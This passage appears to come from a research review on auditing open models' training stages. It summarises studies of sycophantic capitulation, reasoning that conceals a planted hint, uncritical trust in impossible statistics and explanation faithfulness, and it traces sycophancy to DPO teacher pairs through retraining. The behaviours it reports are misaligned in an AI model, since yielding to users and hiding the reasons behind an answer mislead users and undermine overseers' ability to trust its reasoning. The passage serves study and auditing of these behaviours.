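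An outsider also can't easily recover the missing data from the model itself. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods of guessing whether a given text was in OLMo 2's training data. The best methods averaged 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers could score the guesses only because Ai2 had published the data.

A compliance audit compares a developer's conduct with a law, a standard or the developer's own policy. For Tülu 3, a compliance auditor might confirm that GPT-4o rated every answer on all four aspects and that the answer with the highest mean rating always became the chosen answer. The pipeline would pass the audit even though the made-up year for the village bridge was still in the training data.

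## Finding the training stage where misleading behaviour appears

The easiest way to connect a misleading behaviour to training is to find out when it appeared. The auditor runs the same test on every checkpoint the developer saved and looks for where the result changes. Suppose a model gives up correct answers under pressure in 10 percent of trials after pretraining, 12 percent after mid-training, 35 percent after SFT, and 34 percent after both DPO and reinforcement learning. Something in SFT raised the rate, so the auditor can check the SFT data before the preference pairs and reward code.

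This shows at which stage the behaviour changed but doesn't explain why. When OLMo 3 moves from SFT to DPO, the data, the objective and the length of training all change at once, and any of them could have caused the difference. A later stage can also bring out behaviour that the model learned earlier. For example, a base model may have learned deference from dialogue in web text but not show it until it is trained to hold a conversation during SFT. The difference could also be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because developers usually release only one training run per model.

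The test also has to work on every checkpoint. A base model has had little or no training on the finished assistant's chat format and may not respond to the question at all. If such a model rarely yields to users, the auditor must check that it could follow the test before concluding that it resists pressure.

### How much models yield to pressure

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran by far the largest comparison of this kind. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from pretraining, to find out when models begin to change an answer because a user disagrees without offering evidence. A lineage is the chain of checkpoints from a base model's early training to one released model, and several lineages can share a base.

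Huang and Cai test checkpoints on 240 moral questions. In one, the narrator put peanuts instead of chocolate chips in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, because checkpoints answering freely would start from different positions. They run every question twice, once with "wrong" as the first verdict and once with "acceptable". The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without suggesting another ("Are you sure?"), or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Finally, the user asks for a second verdict, and the researchers measure the probabilities the model assigns to the two words.

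The neutral remark is the control. Models often drop a planted verdict when nobody has objected to it, so Huang and Cai subtract that rate. They call what remains capitulation:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing opinion}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral remark})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the planted verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from it.

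Two assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B show why the subtraction matters. On the peanut question, an opposing opinion raised the flip probability from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, another developer's model, and from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's own Instruct model. Subtracting the control leaves an effect of 0.82 for Hermes 3 and 0.11 for Meta's model, whereas the unsubtracted figures would suggest that both give in more often than not. The 0.49 could reflect a fixed verdict rather than indecision. If these figures average over the two planted verdicts, as the formula does, a model that always called the act wrong would score exactly 0.5, because it would always drop "acceptable" and never drop "wrong".

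Capitulation here is broader than sycophantic agreement. One of the two planted verdicts on each question is worse than the other, so some flips are corrections. The model also never chose the planted verdict, so dropping it does not necessarily contradict what the model would say if asked directly. The measure shows how far an unsupported opinion moves an answer, which is a reason for concern but does not prove dishonesty.

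In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data, and was 0.54 in the finished base model. Post-training then lowered it in the Instruct version and raised it in the Think version, in each case by about 0.15 or less. The smaller K2-Horizon model, with 3.7 billion weights, already capitulated at its first public checkpoint and showed no trend over the next 52. In Apertus 8B, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining, and SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some and falling in others.

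These numbers are some evidence against the common view that preference training creates sycophancy, but they have weaknesses. The mid-training rise in OLMo 3 appears when the conversation is written with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, but Huang and Cai could not confirm it with the model's proper chat template because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check. Under the neutral remark, the checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage changed its verdict with probability 0.46, so its second verdict had little to do with its first. Part of the rise may therefore reflect the model learning to follow a conversation. Mid-training also added mathematics, code and question answering along with the instruction data, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

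The planted verdict may also matter. Huang and Cai describe an anonymous study, still under review, that tested whether models abandon their own correct answers under a bare challenge. This behaviour was largely absent from the base models but present after post-training. Another group found that sycophancy rose at OLMo 3's DPO stage, and the next section explains why its result differs.

### Which questions a model yields on

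Huang and Cai recorded the effect of pressure on each question separately, because an auditor cannot tell from an average which questions to examine. They call this record an item map, and they tested how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the released model's map.

Two checkpoints can look alike merely because the same questions are unstable in both, with or without pressure. To remove this overlap, the researchers first predicted the released model's map from the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure. They then added the earlier checkpoint's own map and measured the improvement:

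$$I = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{with map}}}{E_{\text{without map}}}$$

$E$ is the sum of squared prediction errors on questions held back from the fitting. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does not improve prediction. For Tülu 3 8B, the map of its own DPO checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining error. The map of a sibling model, trained from the same Llama base by another route, removed 19 percent.

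Some of that gap is unsurprising. The DPO checkpoint comes just before the released model, so its high score mainly shows that reinforcement learning left the pattern largely unchanged. The change from SFT to DPO is more informative. In OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92, so a good part of the pattern formed during DPO. In the Think version, the scores were 0.89 and 0.91, so most of the pattern was already present after SFT. OLMo 2 32B formed most of its pattern during reinforcement learning. No single stage therefore determines where a model is vulnerable, even within one family of models.

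Pretraining contributed little to the pattern in models that went through SFT. Across six such models, the base model predicted at most 0.15 of the map for stated opinions. Ai2 released five versions of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For those, the base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of a map that pooled all kinds of pressure.

Huang and Cai turned this into an audit exercise for Tülu 3 70B. They took the 48 of 240 questions on which the released model's written replies shifted most under pressure. A list of 48 questions drawn from the model's DPO checkpoint included about 43 of them (a precision of 0.90). A list from a sibling model with the same base included 24 (0.50), and a random list would include about 10. An auditor of an open recipe can test the released model directly, so the more useful lesson is that a list of one model's weak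 spots is a poor guide to another model with the same base. This also limits what an audit of OLMo can reveal about other developers' models.

All the questions are in English and allow only two answers. The error margins reflect variation between questions but not between training runs, so repeating Tülu 3's preference tuning might produce somewhat different results.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

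Unfaithful explanations seem to change differently during training than yielding does. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B Think on multiple-choice questions preceded by a block of metadata containing a wrong answer. They used 100 questions that every checkpoint could usually answer correctly, so that ignorance would not explain a switch to the planted answer, and sampled 20 responses to each. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the planted answer.

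| | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that followed the hint | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of those that concealed it | 43% | 57% | 51% |
| Concealed following as a share of all responses (product of the rows above) | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Concealed cases that still named the metadata | 48% | 57% | 76% |

Dhoot and colleagues conclude that DPO made the model less transparent. After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the planted one, and openly adopted the planted answer anyway, in one case writing "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After DPO, it more often produced a derivation of the planted answer and presented this as its own insight.

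The third row of the table qualifies that conclusion, because concealed following barely rose as a share of all responses. Most of the change at the DPO stage came from a fall in open following, which left concealed cases as a larger share of the responses that followed the hint. The 57 percent figure is relevant to an auditor who wants to know how trustworthy the reasoning is when the model takes a hint, while the 9 percent figure is relevant to a user who wants to know how often concealed following happens. The 9 percent is approximate because the concealment rates include a correction for chance.

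The label "concealed" also overstates how much the model hid. After reinforcement learning, three quarters of the cases with this label still mentioned the metadata, though often a "success rate" field instead of the answer. A person reading that reasoning would at least see that the model had referred to something other than the question. The difference between DPO and reinforcement learning in the second row is not statistically significant.

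The base model's results cannot show where the behaviour began. The model followed the hint in 11 percent of responses and apparently concealed it in 78 percent of those, but many of its responses included no reasoning where a hint could be mentioned. Dhoot and colleagues also had to format the test as a page of worked exam solutions for this model, which raised the share of responses with a readable answer from about 55 percent to over 99 percent. They therefore base no claims on this checkpoint.

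### Trust in impossible statistics

A model can also mislead by passing on evidence that it could have recognised as false. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagree about a number, and asked the models to estimate it. One source backs its claim with a plausible method and either valid or impossible statistics. In the customer-retention version, the impossible statistic is a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400 accounts. A correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide.

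They measured how far the source pulled the estimate away from the others:

$$w = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{mean of the other sources}}{\text{source's figure} - \text{mean of the other sources}}$$

If the others average 80, the source claims 50 and the model answers 56, then the source's weight $w$ is $-24/-30$, or 0.8. A careful reader would give the source less weight when its statistics are impossible. OLMo 3's weights for valid and impossible statistics differed by 0.02 after SFT and again after DPO, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The difference was 0.05 after reinforcement learning and 0.06 after the longer run that produced OLMo 3.1.

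Reinforcement learning did help the model notice a different flaw, technical jargon that does not fit the task. The gap in weight between a sound method and a misapplied one was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, 0.53 in OLMo 3 and 0.61 in OLMo 3.1. Pradhan and Goley call this a monotonic improvement, although the gap narrowed after DPO. The step from OLMo 3 to OLMo 3.1 is the cleanest comparison, because OLMo 3.1 continued the same reinforcement learning run. More of that training made the model better at spotting a misapplied method but had little effect on its treatment of impossible numbers.

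Whether this counts as misleading depends on whether the model could have recognised the error. In the retention version, OLMo 3.1 identified the impossible interval 97 percent of the time when asked to review the source's claim by itself, but its reasoning questioned the interval in only 12 percent of group discussions. In the marketing version, which requires specialist knowledge of permutation tests, it never found the flaw even in isolation, so accepting the number there reflects ignorance. The stage-by-stage figures combine three versions of the task, including the marketing one, so they understate the gap in the retention version between what the model can detect and what it does. Pradhan and Goley tested no checkpoint earlier than SFT, so it is unclear whether the habit began during SFT or earlier.

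### Explanations that predict behaviour

One stage study has mostly good news. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model predicts heart disease in a patient and explains that age was decisive. An observer, here another language model, then has to guess the first model's answer for a patient who differs in age. The researchers compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

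$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 0.10/0.30, so the observer makes a third fewer errors.

In OLMo 3, the gain stayed flat or fell from pretraining to the base model, then rose through post-training, at both 7B and 32B and in the Think and Instruct versions. It peaked at 34.3 percent in OLMo 3.1 32B Think, the checkpoint with the most reinforcement learning. The exception was a drop after the second round of SFT, which turns the shared Think checkpoint into an Instruct model. That round trains on answers without reasoning traces, which is a plausible cause of the drop, but Mayne and colleagues did not test it.

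This is consistent with the hint experiment. The gain is an average over ordinary questions, where the model has no incentive to hide its reasons, while Dhoot and colleagues planted a reason that the model might have an incentive to omit. Explanations that are useful on average can also still mislead badly in some cases. Across the 18 models in the main study, which did not include OLMo, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

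### Answers that miss what the model represents

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared models' answers with their internal states. He asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to make the same judgement from the models' internal activations. He scored both with $d'$, a measure of sensitivity. A $d'$ of zero means chance performance, and a negative value means the model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

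On newspaper articles, the probes had a median sensitivity of 2.66 across models. The answers of OLMo 3 7B started at 0.60 in the base model and fell after SFT to 0.08 in the Think version and −0.28 in the Instruct version. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2 7B fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and then hardly moved, reaching −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 at the end. The one exception among the OLMo models was OLMo 3 Instruct on short chat messages, which stood at −0.09 after SFT and declined only with DPO, to −0.30.

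The average loss from base to final model was 0.34 across six families but only 0.06 for OLMo 3 Think, and individual results varied considerably with the wording of the prompt. Post-training had the opposite effect on another task, in which Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Several base models answered poorly even though the probes could distinguish true from false statements almost perfectly, and post-training corrected the answers.

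The evidence is too weak to call the failures on authorship dishonest. A classifier that only counted words separated the texts as well as the probes did, so a successful probe shows that the information is in the text and survives inside the model, not that the model reached one conclusion and reported another. In many conditions the model gave nearly every text the same answer, and only the strength of its preference varied.

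Laubrock's study does, however, take checkpoint comparison a step further. Because the base and SFT checkpoints have the same architecture, he could join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other to find which layers caused the change. For authorship judgements in OLMo 2 and Apertus, the early layers did. He also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base on 20,000 conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. The extra examples improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbooks but reversed them on chats, where different features mark AI writing. A small, accurate addition to the SFT data therefore made the model worse on a kind of text that the added examples did not cover.

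### Whether the studies agree on a harmful stage

| Study | Behaviour | OLMo models | Where it got worse | Where it improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Cai | Yielding to a user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | Mid-training, and post-training of Think | Post-training of Instruct |
| Dhoot and colleagues | Concealing the use of a hint | OLMo 3 32B Think | DPO, as a share of hints followed | RLVR, as a share of all responses |
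| Pradhan and Goley | Trusting impossible statistics | OLMo 3 32B Think | Already present after SFT | RLVR, slightly |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanations that do not help predict behaviour | OLMo 3 7B and 32B | SFT for Instruct | Post-training overall |
| Laubrock | Misjudging who wrote a text | OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B | Mostly SFT, once DPO | No consistent stage |

The studies do not agree on a stage, and there is little reason to expect them to, because the behaviours differ so much. SFT is suspected most often, but it is also the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so almost anything a researcher measures is likely to change there. The term "SFT" also covers different training. OLMo 3 Instruct goes through SFT twice, and the second round made its explanations less useful while the model as a whole became less prone to yield. An auditor who attributed dishonesty in OLMo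 3 to SFT would have to specify the round, the version and the behaviour. Researchers who tracked the values that OLMo expresses also needed to separate stages, as a later section describes.

The evidence against DPO is narrower but more specific, since it concerns how the model presents a hinted answer and, in Instruct, which questions it yields on. Reinforcement learning has the best results. After it, the model follows fewer hints, is slightly more suspicious of impossible statistics and gives more informative explanations. This is a little surprising, because OLMo 3's mathematics checker creates an incentive to guess. But all five tests require a verdict, an option or an estimate, and none rewards a model for saying that it doesn't know. Finding out whether the checker taught OLMo 3 to guess would require giving the DPO and RLVR checkpoints questions they don't know the answers to, allowing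 them to decline, and counting how often each one does.

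## Testing a suspected cause by retraining the model

To find out what caused a difference between two checkpoints, an auditor can repeat a training stage with one component changed, such as a dataset or a teacher model, and run the same test on the original and retrained models. This is called counterfactual retraining. If sycophantic agreement falls when only the teacher models change, the original teachers contributed to it, even if nothing in their answers looks sycophantic.

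Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) audited OLMo 3 7B Instruct in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Over about 30 training runs, they traced the model's sycophantic agreement to the DPO stage, then to one half of the preference data, and then to the two Qwen models that wrote that half.

### Measuring the behaviour and finding the stage

The test has two turns. The model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the user then objects. If the model replaces its correct answer with a wrong one, the conversation counts as sycophantic. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. In a few, the user claims to have checked a textbook, or cites unnamed experts or research. Those are less clear tests, because giving way to a textbook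 is not obviously dishonest.

Blank and colleagues used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study answered correctly on the first turn, so differences in the models' knowledge do not affect their scores. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions qualified. These questions are fairly easy, and the rates may be different on questions where a model is less confident.

After SFT, OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer in 12.5 percent of conversations. The rate was 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after reinforcement learning. These averages depend heavily on which objections are used. At the DPO checkpoint, one of the 11 objections made the model change its answer 92 percent of the time, while another never did. The objection that never worked serves as an accidental control, showing that the model doesn't change its answer merely because the user speaks again.

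The rise also disappears when the user suggests a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues tried six more objections that name a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" OLMo 3 gave in to these in 97.5 percent of conversations after SFT and 96.7 percent after DPO. The rate was already so high after SFT that DPO had little room to raise it.

### From the dataset to its teachers

About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs are delta-learning pairs from the two Qwen models, and GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. Blank and colleagues trained one model on each part, starting from the SFT checkpoint. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full rise, bringing the rate to 21.1 percent. The delta-learning pairs alone raised it above the official model's rate, to 35 percent in the paper's text and 38.1 percent in its detailed results. Each part has about 125,000 pairs, so the amount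 of data does not explain the difference.

They then kept the delta-learning prompts and changed the teachers. Nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families wrote new answers, and the team trained 15 more students on different combinations, always pairing two teachers from the same family. They also gave the teachers the sycophancy test. The table shows four pairs of teachers, each used in both directions.

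| Chosen teacher (its own rate) | Rejected teacher (its own rate) | Log of the ratio | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
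| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |

The top two rows are the strongest evidence in the study. They use the same prompts and the same two teachers, with only the labels reversed, yet one student gives up 38.1 percent of its correct answers and the other 0.6 percent. Something in the contrast between the two Qwen models must therefore cause the behaviour.

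Reversing the labels is useful as a diagnostic experiment but would be a poor way to build a model. The reversed student scored 39.3 percent on MMLU, compared with 57.7 percent for the student trained on the original labels, partly because it often rambled past the length limit without choosing an option. When the user named a wrong answer, the reversed student still agreed 81.7 percent of the time.

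### Why the ratio between the teachers matters

Blank and colleagues predicted each student's rate from the logarithm of the ratio between its teachers' rates. The reason for using a ratio comes from the DPO loss. Suppose someone sees two answers to a prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and has to work out which one the chosen teacher $C$ wrote and which one the rejected teacher $R$ wrote. If $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each teacher writes answer $y$, the log-odds that $y_1$ came from $C$ are

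$$\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}.$$

In delta learning, the label depends only on which teacher wrote the answer, so DPO trains the student to solve exactly this puzzle. It represents the same log-odds as $\beta[s(y_1) - s(y_2)]$, where $s$ is the score from the DPO loss. The fit is best when

$$\beta\, s(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)},$$

apart from a constant that cancels. An answer thus becomes more likely if it is more typical of the chosen teacher than of the rejected one, even if the chosen teacher seldom writes it.

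The corresponding quantity for sycophancy is $\ln(g_C/g_R)$, where $g_C$ and $g_R$ are the rates at which the two teachers give up correct answers. For the original Qwen pair it is $\ln(13.6/0.6)$, or about 3.1. This explains how a student can become much more sycophantic than either of its teachers, and why Llama 3.1 8B produced a less sycophantic student than Qwen3 32B did, even though it gives in three times as often. Llama's rejected partner also gives in often, so the contrast is small.

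Applying the formula to sycophancy rates is an approximation, because the formula describes answers to the training prompts, and hardly any of those contain an objection from a user. Using $g_C$ and $g_R$ assumes that what the student learns from ordinary prompts also changes its replies to objections, in proportion to the difference between the teachers. The experiments test that assumption, and the log-ratio accounted for 76 percent of the variation between students ($R^2$). The judged half of the dataset fits the same line if $g_C$ is replaced with the average rate of all the models that wrote chosen answers, and $g_R$ with the average rate of those that wrote rejected answers.

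Teacher size could also explain the outcome. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so a high ratio usually also means a large chosen teacher and a small rejected one. Replacing the teachers' sycophancy rates with their parameter counts and repeating the calculation on the published results gives an $R^2$ of about 0.8, so size predicts the outcome at least as well.

Only two pairs in the table can separate the sycophancy account from the size account, and their results conflict. OLMo 2 7B is smaller than OLMo 2 32B but more sycophantic, and choosing the 7B model's answers produced the more sycophantic student, as the sycophancy account predicts. Qwen3 14B is larger than Qwen3 4B but slightly less sycophantic, and choosing the 14B model's answers produced the more sycophantic student (24.5 percent, against 6.6 percent for the reverse), as the size account predicts. The published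 error margins cover variation between test conversations but not between training runs, so the six-point gap in the OLMo 2 pair could be partly luck. The study firmly establishes that the choice of teachers causes the change, but it is less clear that the student picks up the teachers' own sycophancy.

### Changing the objective and the recipe

DPO is one of several methods that train a model by contrasting good and bad answers. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data with six other such methods, and the resulting rates ran from 32.4 to 44.5 percent, at or above the rate for DPO. Two of those results are less reliable because almost half of the second replies with APO-Down, and about a quarter with IPO, contained no readable answer. But ORPO reached 44.1 percent with almost every reply readable, so unreadable replies don't explain the general pattern.

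They also ran SFT on the chosen answers, without the rejected ones. The rate rose a little less than half as much as under DPO, to 21.3 percent. Most of the effect therefore depends on the rejected answers as well. The rise under SFT is harder to explain, because 21.3 percent is well above the 13.6 percent rate of Qwen3 32B, which wrote about half of the chosen answers.

Blank and colleagues also checked the suspected cause on Tülu 3, which has a different base model. DPO on Tülu's official pairs, which a judge labelled, lowered the rate from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. They then kept Tülu's prompts but had Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B write new chosen and rejected answers. When they repeated the DPO stage with these answers, the rate rose to 27.0 percent. Training Tülu's SFT checkpoint on OLMo 3's preference data gave 28.6 percent. The same change in teachers therefore had the same effect on a model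 with different pretraining, SFT and prompts.

That result again holds only for objections that do not name an answer. When the user named a wrong option, Tülu 3 gave in 71.4 percent of the time after SFT, 61.2 percent after its official DPO stage and 59.7 percent after DPO on the Qwen answers. Blank and colleagues argue that the named options don't affect their conclusions, which rest on differences between models. OLMo 3's rates are so close to 100 percent that a difference would be hard to see, but Tülu 3's rate had room to rise and instead fell. Delta learning seems to make models more likely to abandon an answer when a user calls it wrong, but not more likely to adopt an answer the user proposes.

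### What a reader of the data would have concluded

An auditor looking for the cause in OLMo 3's preference pairs would almost certainly have missed it. A direct example of the behaviour needs at least two turns, so Blank and colleagues searched the 10,000 multi-turn pairs for phrases users write when correcting a model, which left 257 candidates. A language model then picked out 11 that concerned facts. In all 11, the user mostly asked for something the model had left out, both answers complied, and the chosen answer was simply better written.

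The team also checked whether the chosen answers agree with users more often in general, which could teach the student that agreement is good. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's position, without telling it which answer was chosen. It rated 5.9 percent of chosen answers and 6.4 percent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one of the two answers agreed with a user's statement, that answer was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time if the statement was false and 87.3 percent of the time if it was true.

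The model trained on this dataset became more than twice as sycophantic, even though the dataset's contents reward correcting users who are wrong and an auditor could reasonably have certified it as training against sycophancy. The dataset contains a dishonesty incentive by the definition used earlier, because the training signal favours features that make a misleading answer more likely on prompts outside the dataset.

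The effect grows with the amount of data. Blank and colleagues trained students on random samples of the delta-learning pairs, and the rate rose from 14.3 percent with 10,000 pairs to 27.3 percent with 50,000 and 33.0 percent with 100,000. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint. This steady increase also suggests that chance differences between training runs are fairly small. Filtering barely reduced the behaviour, as the next section describes, which suggests that the cause is not a few bad pairs that an auditor could remove.

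### The proposed remedy and the study's limits

Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar levels of sycophancy. They suggest that in practice a developer could use a judge that selects from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3 did.

Their own results only partly support this. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 4B have similar rates, 5.3 and 6.7 percent, but choosing the 14B model's answers still doubled the student's rate to 24.5 percent. Llama 3.2 3B and 1B also have similar rates, 26.3 and 24.2 percent, and choosing the 3B model's answers produced a rate of 21.9 percent. The recommendation to use a judge and a pool is better supported because it worked in Tülu 3, but OLMo 3's judged pairs came from a pool of 23 models and still raised the rate from 12.5 to 21.1 percent. A developer who follows the advice would still have to test the trained model.

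The study's stated limits are that it covers only the OLMo and Tülu families, all the students have seven or eight billion parameters, and the test uses one kind of conversation about multiple-choice questions. Larger models may acquire sycophancy in other ways. The test instructions also require a single decisive answer with no explanation, so a model that would normally reply "I still think it's C, but let me check" cannot.

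### Why another study found a fall in the same model

As the previous section described, Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 7B already yielded to users before post-training, and that the finished Instruct model yielded less than the base model. This finding and the rise at DPO can both be true because the comparisons cover different stretches of training. Blank and colleagues tested nothing earlier than the SFT checkpoint, so their results don't show where that checkpoint's 12.5 percent rate came from. If SFT had lowered the rate first, DPO could have raised it again and still left the Instruct model below the base model.

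The two tests also put the model in different situations. In the retraining study, the model gives up its own correct factual answer, whereas Huang and Cai planted a moral verdict and subtracted the flips that followed a neutral remark. Three of the differences could plausibly reverse the result.

One difference between the two studies is the subject matter. Huang and Cai repeated their test on 240 factual claims, again with verdicts they had written themselves. On these claims, OLMo 3's capitulation rose from 0.39 in the base model to 0.50 in the finished Instruct model, while on moral questions it fell. Their result on factual claims is therefore in the same direction as the retraining study's, even with planted answers. But they compared the base model with the final one, so their result does not show how much of the rise happened during DPO.

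Another problem is that the capitulation score subtracts how often the model drops a planted moral verdict after a neutral remark from how often it does so after an opposing opinion. From DPO onwards, the Instruct model tends to drop the verdict even without any pressure from the user, which can lower the score. Suppose the model drops the verdict 90 percent of the time after an opposing opinion at two checkpoints, but after a neutral remark it does so 40 percent of the time at the earlier checkpoint and 55 percent at the later one. Capitulation would fall from 0.50 to 0.35, even though the model gives in to opposing users just as often. This problem should be smaller when the model generates the verdict itself, because it is less likely to keep a verdict that was planted.

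The third is whether the user offers an alternative. The fall on moral questions occurred when users stated the opposite verdict, which resembles the MMLU objections that name a wrong option. On those objections, OLMo 3 also yielded heavily before DPO and slightly less afterwards, so the studies may agree more than their headline results suggest.

Most of this could be settled by one experiment that gives factual questions to the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, using both the model's own answers and planted ones. The user would object with an alternative, object without one, or make a neutral remark. If the rise at DPO appears only for the model's own answers, planting the answer hides it. If the rise shrinks after subtracting how often the model changes its answer following a neutral remark, some of what looks like sycophancy is general instability. It would also help to give the moral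 questions to the students trained with original and reversed Qwen labels. A large gap between them would show that the teachers affect moral verdicts too, while a small gap would suggest that the two tests measure largely separate habits.

### Other effects of teachers and judges

Two further studies from October 2026 make it more plausible that preference pairs pass on traits that nobody put there, although neither measured sycophancy by retraining. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a fixed pair of teachers gives away. Take some feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If the chosen teacher uses it in a share $p_C$ of its answers and the rejected teacher in a share $p_R$, then someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with accuracy

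$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_C - p_R|.$$

With shares of 70 and 30 percent, the guess is right 70 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two teachers doesn't help, because every new pair has the same bias. With a pool of teachers, the model that uses more bullet points sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so the bias can average out, unless the feature correlates with quality, for example if stronger models also tend to write longer answers.

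This fits the sycophancy results but doesn't fully explain them. The training prompts contain almost no objections, so yielding to an objection can't be the difference between large and small models that the student learns from. The student must pick up some other difference, perhaps in tone or in how the models follow instructions, that also makes it give way under pressure. Neither group has identified that difference.

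Curci and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data by training models on them. They took the preference prompts for OLMo 2 1B, whose original answers came from many models and a judge, and had single pairs of teachers write new answers. The original data raised the OLMo model's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the data from single pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. On TruthfulQA, the gains were 4.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. Six other small models showed a similar gap. They report that adding more teachers recovers part of the loss for most models, even without a judge. Ettinger and colleagues found that delta-learning pairs alone did about as well as judged pairs for OLMo 3, so a fixed pair of teachers does not always hurt benchmark scores.

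*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) studies a preference that misleads nobody but is easy to track. Language models asked to name a brand of running shoe usually name Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then pick, they tend to choose Brooks. Parikh gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B lists containing both best-known and recommended brands. SFT changed the choice only a little, while DPO raised the probability of the recommended brand over the best-known one by 24, 11 and 16 points respectively. Yet a search of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in the relevant categories found the recommended brand in three chosen answers and one rejected answer.

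The suspected source is the judge, which for Tülu 3 was GPT-4o. When GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu's choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points (90 percent interval 2 to 14). Parikh calls this a partial answer, and it is weaker evidence than the sycophancy audit, mainly because nobody retrained a model with a different judge. The GPT-4o that supplied the brands is also a later version than the one that labelled the data. And when OLMo 3 7B writes out its answers instead of having its probabilities measured, the change appears at reinforcement learning, not at DPO.

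That experiment would be fairly cheap. An auditor could repeat Lambert and colleagues' comparison of five judges, then test the resulting models with the brand questions and the 11 objections. Since the rest of the training would be identical, the choice of judge would be the cause if each model leaned towards its own judge's brands, or if some models gave in to users more than others.

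## Tracing behaviour to training examples and predicting it in advance

Retraining can show that one half of a dataset made a model worse, but not which of the 125,000 pairs in that half were responsible. Testing the pairs one at a time would take a training run for each. Training data attribution avoids this by scoring every training example for how much it contributed to a behaviour. An auditor can then remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain once and see whether the behaviour weakens. Related methods try to predict a dataset's effects before anyone trains on it.

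### From a behaviour to a ranking of training pairs

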